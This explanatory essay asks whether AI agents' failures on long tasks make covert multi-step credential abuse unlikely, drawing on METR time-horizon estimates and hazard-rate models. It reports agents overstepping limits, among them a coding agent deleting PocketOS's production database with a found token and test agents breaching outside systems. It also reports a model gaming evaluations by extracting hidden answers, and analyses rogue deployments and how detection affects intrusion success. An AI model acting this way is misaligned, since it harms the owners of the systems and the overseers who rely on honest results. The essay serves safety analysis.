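# Long-task unreliability of AI agents and the feasibility of multi-step credential abuse

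## The argument that agents are too unreliable to misuse their access

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools. The model produces an action, such as a command or a web request. Software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next action. Unlike a chatbot, which waits after answering each message, an agent can take hundreds of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, likewise defines agents as systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision". A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to stop.

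Companies give agents real passwords, keys and permissions so that they can write software, run servers and deal with customers. Agents also fail many of the long tasks they get. Some people find this reassuring because they think an agent that cannot reliably finish a long legitimate task could hardly carry out an equally long misuse of its access in secret.

### How agents come to hold credentials

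A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system with certain permissions. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a web application that runs on rented cloud machines. To test a fix, the agent has to start a machine and read some logs, which requires a cloud key. The developer may give the agent the key, but often nobody does, because it is already in a file or setting on the developer's computer, where the agent can read it along with everything else.

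Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, describes this inheritance as ordinary practice, with agents picking up whatever cloud profiles, code-hosting tokens and package-publishing tokens the developer already has available. Most of these are bearer secrets, so anyone who holds one can use it from any machine for anything it permits. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a coding agent needs a command line for its job and runs in an environment that contains keys, so every command it issues can use them.

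These credentials usually give an agent far more access than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues of one code repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. A narrower token would be enough for this task, but the next task might be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve a different repository. People tire of granting permissions one at a time. The paper cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the permission requests they saw.

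The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that organisations often grant agents overly broad permissions at the design stage, and advises them to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The argument from unreliability matters so much because permissions are often broad and hard to limit in advance. If every credential were narrow, an agent's competence at misusing it would matter much less.

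A task is sanctioned if somebody gave it to the agent and the agent does it by permitted means. Credential abuse is using a credential, whether received or found, for something the credential's owner did not permit. In the cloud example, starting a test machine is sanctioned and copying the customer database is abuse. The cloud provider's access checks may allow both requests, since the key is valid for both.

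### Accidents, single forbidden acts and misuse over many stages

An accident is damage that an agent does by mistake while working on a sanctioned task. For example, an agent told to delete old test machines might delete a live one with a similar name. Unreliability doesn't protect against accidents, because it causes them.

A single forbidden act is different because the agent exceeds its permission, but only once. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, hit a credential mismatch during routine work in a test environment. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent searched the code, found a token in an unrelated file and used it in one call to delete the company's production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and heise online's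 *AI agent deletes data* quotes the company's complaint that nothing had warned it of the token's much wider powers. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) treats the deletion as a mistake caused by misreading the task, so the line between an accident and a forbidden act is not always clear. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a smaller case, in which an assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list in the process.

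Neither kind of event is the subject here. The question is about misuse that takes many stages, where a stage is a part of an intrusion that must succeed before the next can begin. In general terms the agent has to:

- find a credential, or turn to a new use one that it already holds
- test what the credential opens
- gain wider permissions, if the first ones fall short
- move from the first system to others
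- reach the goal, such as copying data or changing a program.

The agent must also stay unnoticed during all of these. A misuse is covert if those who could stop it do not notice it in the time it needs to succeed. That might be ten minutes if the agent is copying one file, or months if it is to keep its access.

Such a chain can be long. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests agents on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps on a company network and one with 7 steps on an industrial control system.

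The argument from unreliability is about agents' ability, so if it is sound, it applies no matter where the aim of misusing access comes from. An outsider can hide instructions in text that the agent reads (prompt injection), or a user can ask for the misuse directly. The agent can also arrive at the misuse by itself while pursuing its task. Agents that OpenAI was testing did so in July 2026, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So did agents in AISI's *Incident Report*, which acted against real people and organisations to solve a test challenge.

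### The argument in five premises

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, gave a careful version of the argument in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It asked whether agents of that line could, within six months, acquire and defend the resources to run independently of humans. It estimated that the model had an even chance of finishing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes, and an 80% chance only on tasks of about half an hour. Even on an aggressive projection of the trend, the tasks with an even chance of success stayed below 20 hours. METR reasoned that agents hiding from police or fraud investigators would need to be robust and reliable at much more complex operations. Agents also did worse in messy settings than on benchmarks, since earlier ones could solve hour-long programming problems and still make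 catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore judged independent operation very unlikely.

The figures are now history, because agents have become much more capable since. METR was also writing about agents that sustain themselves, which is more demanding than the abuse of one company's cloud key. But the reasoning carries over, and early in 2026 much the same reasoning served to explain why nobody had reported an attack that an AI system carried out alone from beginning to end. In general form it runs:

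1. Agents often fail tasks that take a skilled person hours.
2. A covert misuse of many stages is at least that long.
3. The chance of success falls with every further step.
4. Agents seldom recover from errors.
5. Concealment makes errors costlier.

Therefore such a misuse would almost certainly fail.

Premises 1 and 2 alone support only the claim that a misuse would often fail. The "almost certainly" in the conclusion depends on the other three premises, so the argument can gradually weaken without any premise being plainly false.

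The argument also assumes that success at sanctioned tasks predicts success at a forbidden task of the same length. That prediction could err in either direction. A sanctioned task usually comes with instructions and with people who want it to succeed, while an intruder faces people who want it to fail. But a sanctioned task normally has one required result, and an intruder may be content with any of several routes or targets. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but performing significantly worse when the work called for strategic judgment, stealth or a model of an adversary. Covert misuse involves both kinds of work, since an agent that tries a key on a system learns at once whether the key works but may never learn whether somebody saw the attempt.

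The length of the task in premise 2 depends on the credential as much as on the goal. The PocketOS token could already delete everything, so the agent didn't need to gain wider permissions or move to another system, and a job that might have taken several stages took one call. Granting an agent broad access shortens every misuse that the access makes possible. An estimate of how many hours a misuse would take is therefore specific to one set of permissions and can't be applied to an agent that has more.

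On one reading, premise 3 is close to a logical truth, because if a misuse needs every step to succeed, adding a step cannot make it more likely to work. The dispute is about how fast the chance of success falls as steps are added, which depends largely on premise 4. Recovery means noticing an error and returning to a state from which the task can still succeed. An agent that recovers well can get a step wrong several times and lose only time, so it may finish a long chain of steps slowly. Without recovery, an error at any step can ruin the whole run.

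Mistakes can be harder to recover from when an agent has to avoid detection. A coding agent that mistypes a password during a sanctioned task can try again. During covert misuse, the same mistake might raise an alert that leads the owner to revoke the credential, and the agent's skill at recovering from errors would then be no help. How often this happens depends on the defenders. An alert that nobody reads doesn't stop the intruder, and in one scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, misuse of a trusted agent's permissions leaves audit logs that look legitimate, which delays detection.

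### Three conclusions that people run together

"Such a misuse would almost certainly fail" can mean that one attempt would probably fail, that no attempt among many would succeed, or that a success could not last, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. When *q* is 1%, that chance is 63% for a hundred attempts and 95% for three hundred. So an agent that fails on almost every run can still be almost certain to succeed at least once, provided that enough runs make the attempt.

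Real attempts are not independent. If every run meets the same obstacle and no run can get past it, repetition adds nothing. Failures can also bring the series to an end, because a defender who notices one may close the way for all the others. Let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt has this effect. Each attempt then ends in success with probability *q*, in a shutdown with probability (1 − *q*)*d*, or in another try. However many tries follow, the chance of ever succeeding is

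*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*).

If *q* stays at 1% and half of all failures lead to a shutdown, the chance of eventual success is about 2%. If one failure in ten does, it is about 9%, and if one in a hundred does, it is about 50%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real system, but they show that the inference from "one attempt would probably fail" to "no attempt would succeed" depends heavily on how often defenders notice failures and act on them.

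Whether successful misuse could last is a separate question. In early 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and asked about "rogue deployments", meaning sets of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. According to METR, agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not hide one of significant scale from an active investigation or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

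Such a finding is reassuring only about harms that take time. An agent that wants continued control of a network has to avoid being found and removed. But if an agent copies a secret file or deletes a database, the owner has lost the secret or the data even if they discover the agent an hour later.

### Why the answer matters

If agents could not succeed at covert misuse, the fact that they have not tried is weak evidence of restraint. An agent that would abuse a credential given a fair chance may behave just like one that never would, as long as neither has the chance. Their good record would then reflect inability, and it could lapse as agents improve. If agents could succeed, a large number of runs with broad credentials and no attempts would be much better evidence that they are disposed not to misuse their access. This inference assumes that agents judge their own chances roughly correctly.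 A willing agent that overrates its chances will try anyway, and its failed attempt is good evidence that it lacks restraint, even if the attempt never came close to working.

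## How long a task agents can finish

According to premise 1, agents often fail tasks that take a skilled person hours. The best-known evidence comes from METR, which has estimated task horizons for more than 30 models. A task horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes and an 80% horizon of half an hour.

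### From human hours to a horizon

METR's procedure, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts by timing people. Its suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and automatic scoring. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average would (for times of one hour and four hours, it is two hours, not two and a half). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

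The agent then makes six runs at every task, and the scorer marks each one as a success or a failure. METR's staff look for runs that got their score by cheating and count those as failures too. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *t* is the length of a task and *p* the predicted chance of success, the curve is

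ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

A more able agent has a higher α. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the left side by the slope β, so a larger β means success falls off faster. The two horizons are the task lengths at which *p* is 50% and 80%, where the left side is zero and about 1.39 respectively.

For example, METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is about 3.4 doublings longer than the 80% horizon, so β is about 0.4. With a slope this shallow, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on half-hour tasks still succeeds half the time on tasks ten times as long.

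All of these hours measure how long a person would take, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that succeeds at a 12-hour task might therefore finish it in an afternoon, and a defender who expected an intruder to need 12 hours would have much less time to react.

METR uses "long task" to mean something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, by contrast, as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand agents could share them out. It treats searching an enormous text for a single item the same way. Looking through a company's files for a password might take a person days, but in METR's sense it is many short tasks, so an agent's time horizon doesn't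 limit whether it can do the search.

Tasks near a model's 50% horizon vary widely in how often the model completes them. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded on every run for around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance, in which case ten attempts would almost always include a success. If GPT-5 made ten attempts at one task picked at random from that group, and had a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed tasks, its chance of at least one success would be about two in three, because retries would not help with the third of tasks it never solves.

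### The estimates from Opus 4.5 onwards

The table lists METR's 50% horizons for three Anthropic models. Opus 4.5 appears twice because METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in early 2026 and estimated the model's horizon again.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, on 170 tasks | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5, on 228 tasks | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h |
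| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

The figure for Opus 4.6 dates from after 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The figure's wide range troubled METR's own staff. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that she did not take the specific number literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those are guesses. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes her colleague David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". To place an agent on the scale, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it solves, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite.

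METR reached the limit of what its task suite could measure when it tested Mythos Preview in May 2026, and it now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Even so, the lower end of the interval for Mythos is longer than an eight-hour working day, which was not true of Opus 4.6.

METR has since moved towards other kinds of test. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks, focusing on whether the model would speed up AI research. One task was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another drew on a collection of rated conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that measuring them has become harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated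 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added open-ended tasks and tasks much longer than any in the old suite. Progress was still exponential on work that a computer can check, but the models were weaker on work that needs judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the results useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it.

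The growth rate of the 50% horizon is easier to establish than its absolute length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the larger suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

So the best models now have at least an even chance of finishing well-specified software tasks that take a person a full working day. Premise 1 was a fair description of agents in November 2025. Today it holds only for longer tasks, or when someone needs a better than even chance of success.

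### Higher reliability and longer tasks

The tasks agents can finish are much shorter when they must succeed more than half the time. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 42 minutes on the larger suite, and Opus 4.6's was about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. A company that wants an agent to succeed four times out of five could trust Opus 4.6 with an hour's work.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would dominate the result. Taken literally, the curve for Opus 4.5 puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That estimate isn't credible, because unfair or wrongly scored tasks lower every agent's success rate regardless of ability, but it shows how little we can learn from these data about very high reliability.

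The same shallow slope also weakens the argument from unreliability. Because a logistic curve is symmetrical, if an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon, the curve predicts that it will succeed 20% of the time on tasks ten times as long as that horizon. For Opus 4.6, that means tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks. The argument depends on failure being almost certain, and a 20% success rate is far from that, even though such an agent "often fails" and no business would rely on it.

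This prediction is an extrapolation, because METR's suite has hardly any tasks of that length. If an agent ran a constant risk of a fatal error in every hour of work, its success rate would fall much faster. Whether a 20% chance is good enough depends on who is using the agent. An employer would find it useless, because they pay for every failed run. Someone who wants a single copy of a customer database may be satisfied with 20%, depending on what happens after the failures.

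Nguyen and Fithian give two reasons to treat the 80% figures with particular care. First, they estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty for AI models rose fairly steadily, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. If a model's 80% horizon falls in or near this range, a tiny change in ability could move it by many minutes. Second, they found, as earlier work for METR had, that the curves predict unseen results better when all models share one slope. If that is right, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, and some of the apparent differences in this ratio are noise. METR's original paper put the ratio at roughly five, while METR's first estimates for Opus 4.5 put it at nearly eleven.

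### Failed runs that were successful exploits

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, raised the different problem of what should count as a failure. When METR began running the model on its 228 tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions, and these exploits exposed information about the secret tests that would score its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

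METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways, which differed in how they treated runs where the model cheated. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, and other evidence led it to believe that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

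The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though the model's behaviour is the same in both. METR's standard rule is right for a company that wants working software, because a program that only fools its tests is useless to it. But the argument from unreliability relies on failures at permitted tasks as evidence that an agent could not carry out forbidden ones, and some of Sol's recorded failures are evidence of the opposite. In those cases, the agent found material it was not supposed to see and used it to get a result in a way nobody had permitted. An agent that finds and misuses a credential does something similar.

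The 270-hour figure doesn't show that Sol could carry out an intrusion of that length. METR assigned hours to its tasks by timing or estimating the honest work. A task that takes a programmer 20 hours to solve might take ten minutes to cheat on if the answer is in an unprotected file. The 270 hours therefore measure how much honest work the exploits avoided, not how hard the exploits were. A company's network also usually has people and software working to stop intruders, which a test environment lacks.

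The standard rule, which gives the 11.3 hours, may understate an agent's ability at sanctioned work as well, because a run in which the agent cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The same model could therefore get a longer or shorter horizon under slightly different instructions.

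### Errors in both directions

Some limits of the method probably make the measured horizons too short. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more and only five take 16 hours or more, so the suite has few tasks that the best models can fail. The human times for the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis, treating the times people take to finish tasks as uncertain. An error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including those attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every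 version.

The most serious objection to METR's time horizons is that they are too long because the tasks are too clean. The tasks are self-contained, with precise instructions and a definite test of success, unlike most real work. METR itself reported much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks in its original paper, and later found that agents' scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

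Recent figures from companies' own work suggest how large the gap is. In its November 2026 report *Research acceleration*, OpenAI published success rates for research tasks that its staff delegate to agents. Agents completed 46% of the tasks that take two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. This suggests that OpenAI's agents have an even chance of completing tasks that take perhaps three hours, far below the 16 hours or more that METR estimated for Mythos Preview in the spring. Success rates also varied greatly with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

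The gap looks even wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons for the same models and found that METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. He put the METR-style horizon for the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure, which implies an OpenAI horizon of about 12 minutes.

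These ratios are uncertain because METR did not measure the longer horizons. Naam's comparison uses estimates extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and an error in that conversion would affect every ratio. Staff may also have given agents some impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. But the direction of the gap doesn't depend on his conversion. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, tested six models on real tasks from its own work. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest index scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) likewise describes Opus 5.5 as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

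Agents can still finish some long tasks at a real company. Two months before it published the 46% figure, OpenAI announced in a report also called *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's agents thus finish some jobs that would take a person several days but fail about half of those that would take two to four hours. The time a job would take a person is a rough guide to whether an agent will finish it, and how clearly the job is defined may matter as much.

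How much the clean-task objection helps the argument from unreliability depends on which features of real work give agents trouble, and one of these is context. METR's human testers had never seen the projects before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and an experienced employee would often need less. METR therefore warns against equating an eight-hour horizon with eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. Like a new hire, though, an outside intruder doesn't know the network, so the time a person without context would need may be the right comparison for intrusions. An agent that already works inside the company may even have an advantage, because it has read some of the code and settings that an outsider would have to discover.

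The standard of quality also differs. A reviewer may reject code that passes every automatic test because other programmers could not maintain it, and a research manager may reject a sound analysis of the wrong question, but a script that copies a database only has to work once. The discount that OpenAI's and Epoch's results suggest is therefore probably too large for steps in a misuse where the agent can see immediately whether it succeeded, such as trying a key. It may be about right for deciding which system is worth the risk, where the agent must use its own judgment.

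## How errors add up over many steps

Premise 3 is that each additional step lowers the chance of success. The size of the drop depends on how an error affects the rest of the run. The simplest assumption is that any error makes the whole run fail.

### The product of the steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting all of them right is

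*p*^*n*.

AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. An agent that got each step right 95% of the time would complete all 32 in 19% of its runs. At 99% per step, that would rise to 72%. The agent would need about 97.9% per step to complete all 32 in half of its runs.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, under this formula, small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the number of steps an agent can complete. The number it can complete with probability *s* is ln *s* / ln *p*, which grows very quickly as *p* approaches 1. An agent has an even chance of completing 34 steps if it has a 98% chance of getting each step right, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 steps at 99.9%. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice. People usually treat the formula as bad news for AI, and the paper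 traces similar assumptions to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide called "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

The formula holds only if *p* is the same at every step, steps are independent, and the agent never recovers from an error. Its result also depends on what counts as a step. If each of the 32 steps took ten commands, and the agent got 99% of its commands right, the formula would give a 4% chance of completing the attack rather than 72%. That estimate would be far too low for most agents, which can usually retry a mistyped command.

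### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, avoided the problem of counting steps in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured a task by the time a person needs for it, as METR does, and borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. An agent's hazard rate is the chance that it makes a fatal error in the next minute of the task, given that it hasn't made one so far. Ord proposed that this rate is constant. If *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

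0.5^(*t*/*T*).

The horizon *T* works like a radioactive half-life. The agent succeeds 50% of the time on tasks as long as its horizon, 25% of the time at twice that length and 6% of the time at four times. An hour of work has the same success rate whether it is described as one task or as six ten-minute tasks in a row, because the rate depends on the total time.

If Ord's constant-hazard model were right, the argument from unreliability would be strong. The model predicts that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 0.1% chance of completing a 120-hour task, compared with 20% on METR's logistic curve.

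Ord fitted his model to the results in METR's original 2025 paper, which covered 170 tasks. He plotted his curves over METR's for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others, although his have only one adjustable number and METR's have two. A constant hazard also implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that paper, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

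He called the results "merely suggestive" of a constant hazard, said that somebody should compare the curves with a formal statistical test, and left open whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of task. METR's human testers didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard their success rate at 12 hours would be 6%, but it was above 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, or the human data may mix strong testers with weak ones, which can produce this result even if each tester has a constant hazard.

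### Testing the half-life on Opus 4.5

METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. If the hazard were constant, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times as long, or about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that this was about the same as for older models.

A curve that passes through both of these points has to fall steeply at first and then flatten out. The Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, can do this. It gives the chance of success at length *t* as

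exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*),

where λ stretches or shrinks the curve and the shape *k* sets how the hazard changes during a task. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if *k* is above 1, it rises.

A Weibull curve that gives an 80% chance of success at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes must have a shape parameter of ln(ln 0.5 / ln 0.8) / ln(289/27), or about 0.48. At four times the 50% horizon, about 19 hours, this curve gives a 26% chance of success, while a constant hazard gives 6%. METR's later estimates for the same model on the larger suite, 320 minutes for the 50% horizon and 42 minutes for the 80% horizon, give a shape of 0.56 and a 22% chance at four times the 50% horizon.

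This is weaker evidence against a constant hazard than it looks, because METR read both points off its fitted logistic curve and did not observe them directly. Anything that distorts that curve also distorts a Weibull curve drawn through the two points. METR (2026) examined the main source of distortion in a March research note. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few of these failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

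METR tested the effect on Opus 4.6 by changing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A Weibull curve through those two points has a shape of at least 0.75, which is much closer to a constant hazard. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 also dates from before METR fixed the curve-fitting mistake that had made every curve slightly too flat.

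So much of the departure from Ord's model may come from rare failures on tasks that take a person a few minutes. Those failures matter to anyone who wants a dependable assistant, but they are weak evidence of whether an agent could complete 40 hours of work.

### A falling hazard

Gus Hamilton made a more thorough test by fitting Weibull curves to METR's results for each model, rather than to two points on another curve. The shape was significantly below 1 for every AI model. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because a Weibull curve has an extra adjustable number and can always fit at least as well as a constant hazard.

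According to Ord, the shapes for AI models cluster around 0.6 and have changed little as models improved. Progress has come from changes in λ, which lower the hazard throughout a task. The shape for humans was about 0.37, so if a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord was puzzled that the shape Hamilton found for Opus 4.5 was about the same as for other models, since an unusually low shape would have explained the wide gap between the model's two horizons.

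The curves agree at the 50% horizon and then separate. The last two rows of this table use the first estimates for Opus 4.5.

| Curve | Success at twice the 50% horizon | At four times | At ten times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 35% | 20% | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.48 | 38% | 26% | 12% |
| METR's logistic curve | 40% | 31% | 21% |

The right-hand column matters most to the argument from unreliability, but METR's data are least informative about it. Ten times the horizon of Opus 4.5 is 48 hours, and no task in METR's suite takes more than 30. Within the suite's range, METR found that Weibull and logistic curves predicted results on held-out tasks about equally well. The difference between 6% and 21% at ten times the horizon therefore comes mostly from the choice of formula. The curves also differ for very short tasks, and Ord notes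 that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic one.

A falling hazard curve doesn't have to mean that the hazard really falls during a task, as Ord had already pointed out in a footnote to his 2025 paper. If it did, that would be bad for defenders, because an agent that had survived the first stages of an intrusion would be less likely to fail in each hour that followed.

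If half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of a fatal error in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance, then 25.5% of all runs fail in the first hour. Of the runs that survive nine hours, only about 1% fail in the tenth. The overall failure rate falls even though the risk within each task stays constant, because nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed by then and those that remain are almost all on easy tasks.

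Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve alone can't distinguish between these explanations. If a model's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, its logistic curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is about a tenth.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, so the chance that both runs succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. The chance that both succeed should be higher than that of the single longer run if the hazard rises as a task goes on, and lower if it falls.

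When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of METR's two data sets, the five strongest models, including GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, all showed signs of a rising hazard. In the newer data set, only three of the five strong models that Zhao could test in the same way did, and when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten strongest did.

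Zhao's test also relies on some assumptions that nobody can check with METR's data. One is that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Another is that an eight-hour task behaves like a four-hour task with four more hours added to the end. If long tasks are harder from the start because they involve more difficult ideas, the same numbers could appear without any change in hazard during a run. So Hamilton's curves describe how success varies with task length, but they don't show that agents become less likely to fail as a run continues.

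### Tasks an agent always solves and tasks it never solves

Hard and easy tasks exist at every length, which is why GPT-5 either always or never solved about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI models: 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. The figure would be about 60% if every run succeeded independently with the probability that the curve predicts for a task of that length.

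The product formula understates the chance of completing a long chain when it uses an average *p* for networks of varying difficulty. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of the networks and 91% on the other half, for an average of 95%. It completes 32 steps in 72% of runs on the easier networks and 5% on the harder ones. Its overall success rate is 39%, about twice the 19% that the formula gives for a uniform 95%.

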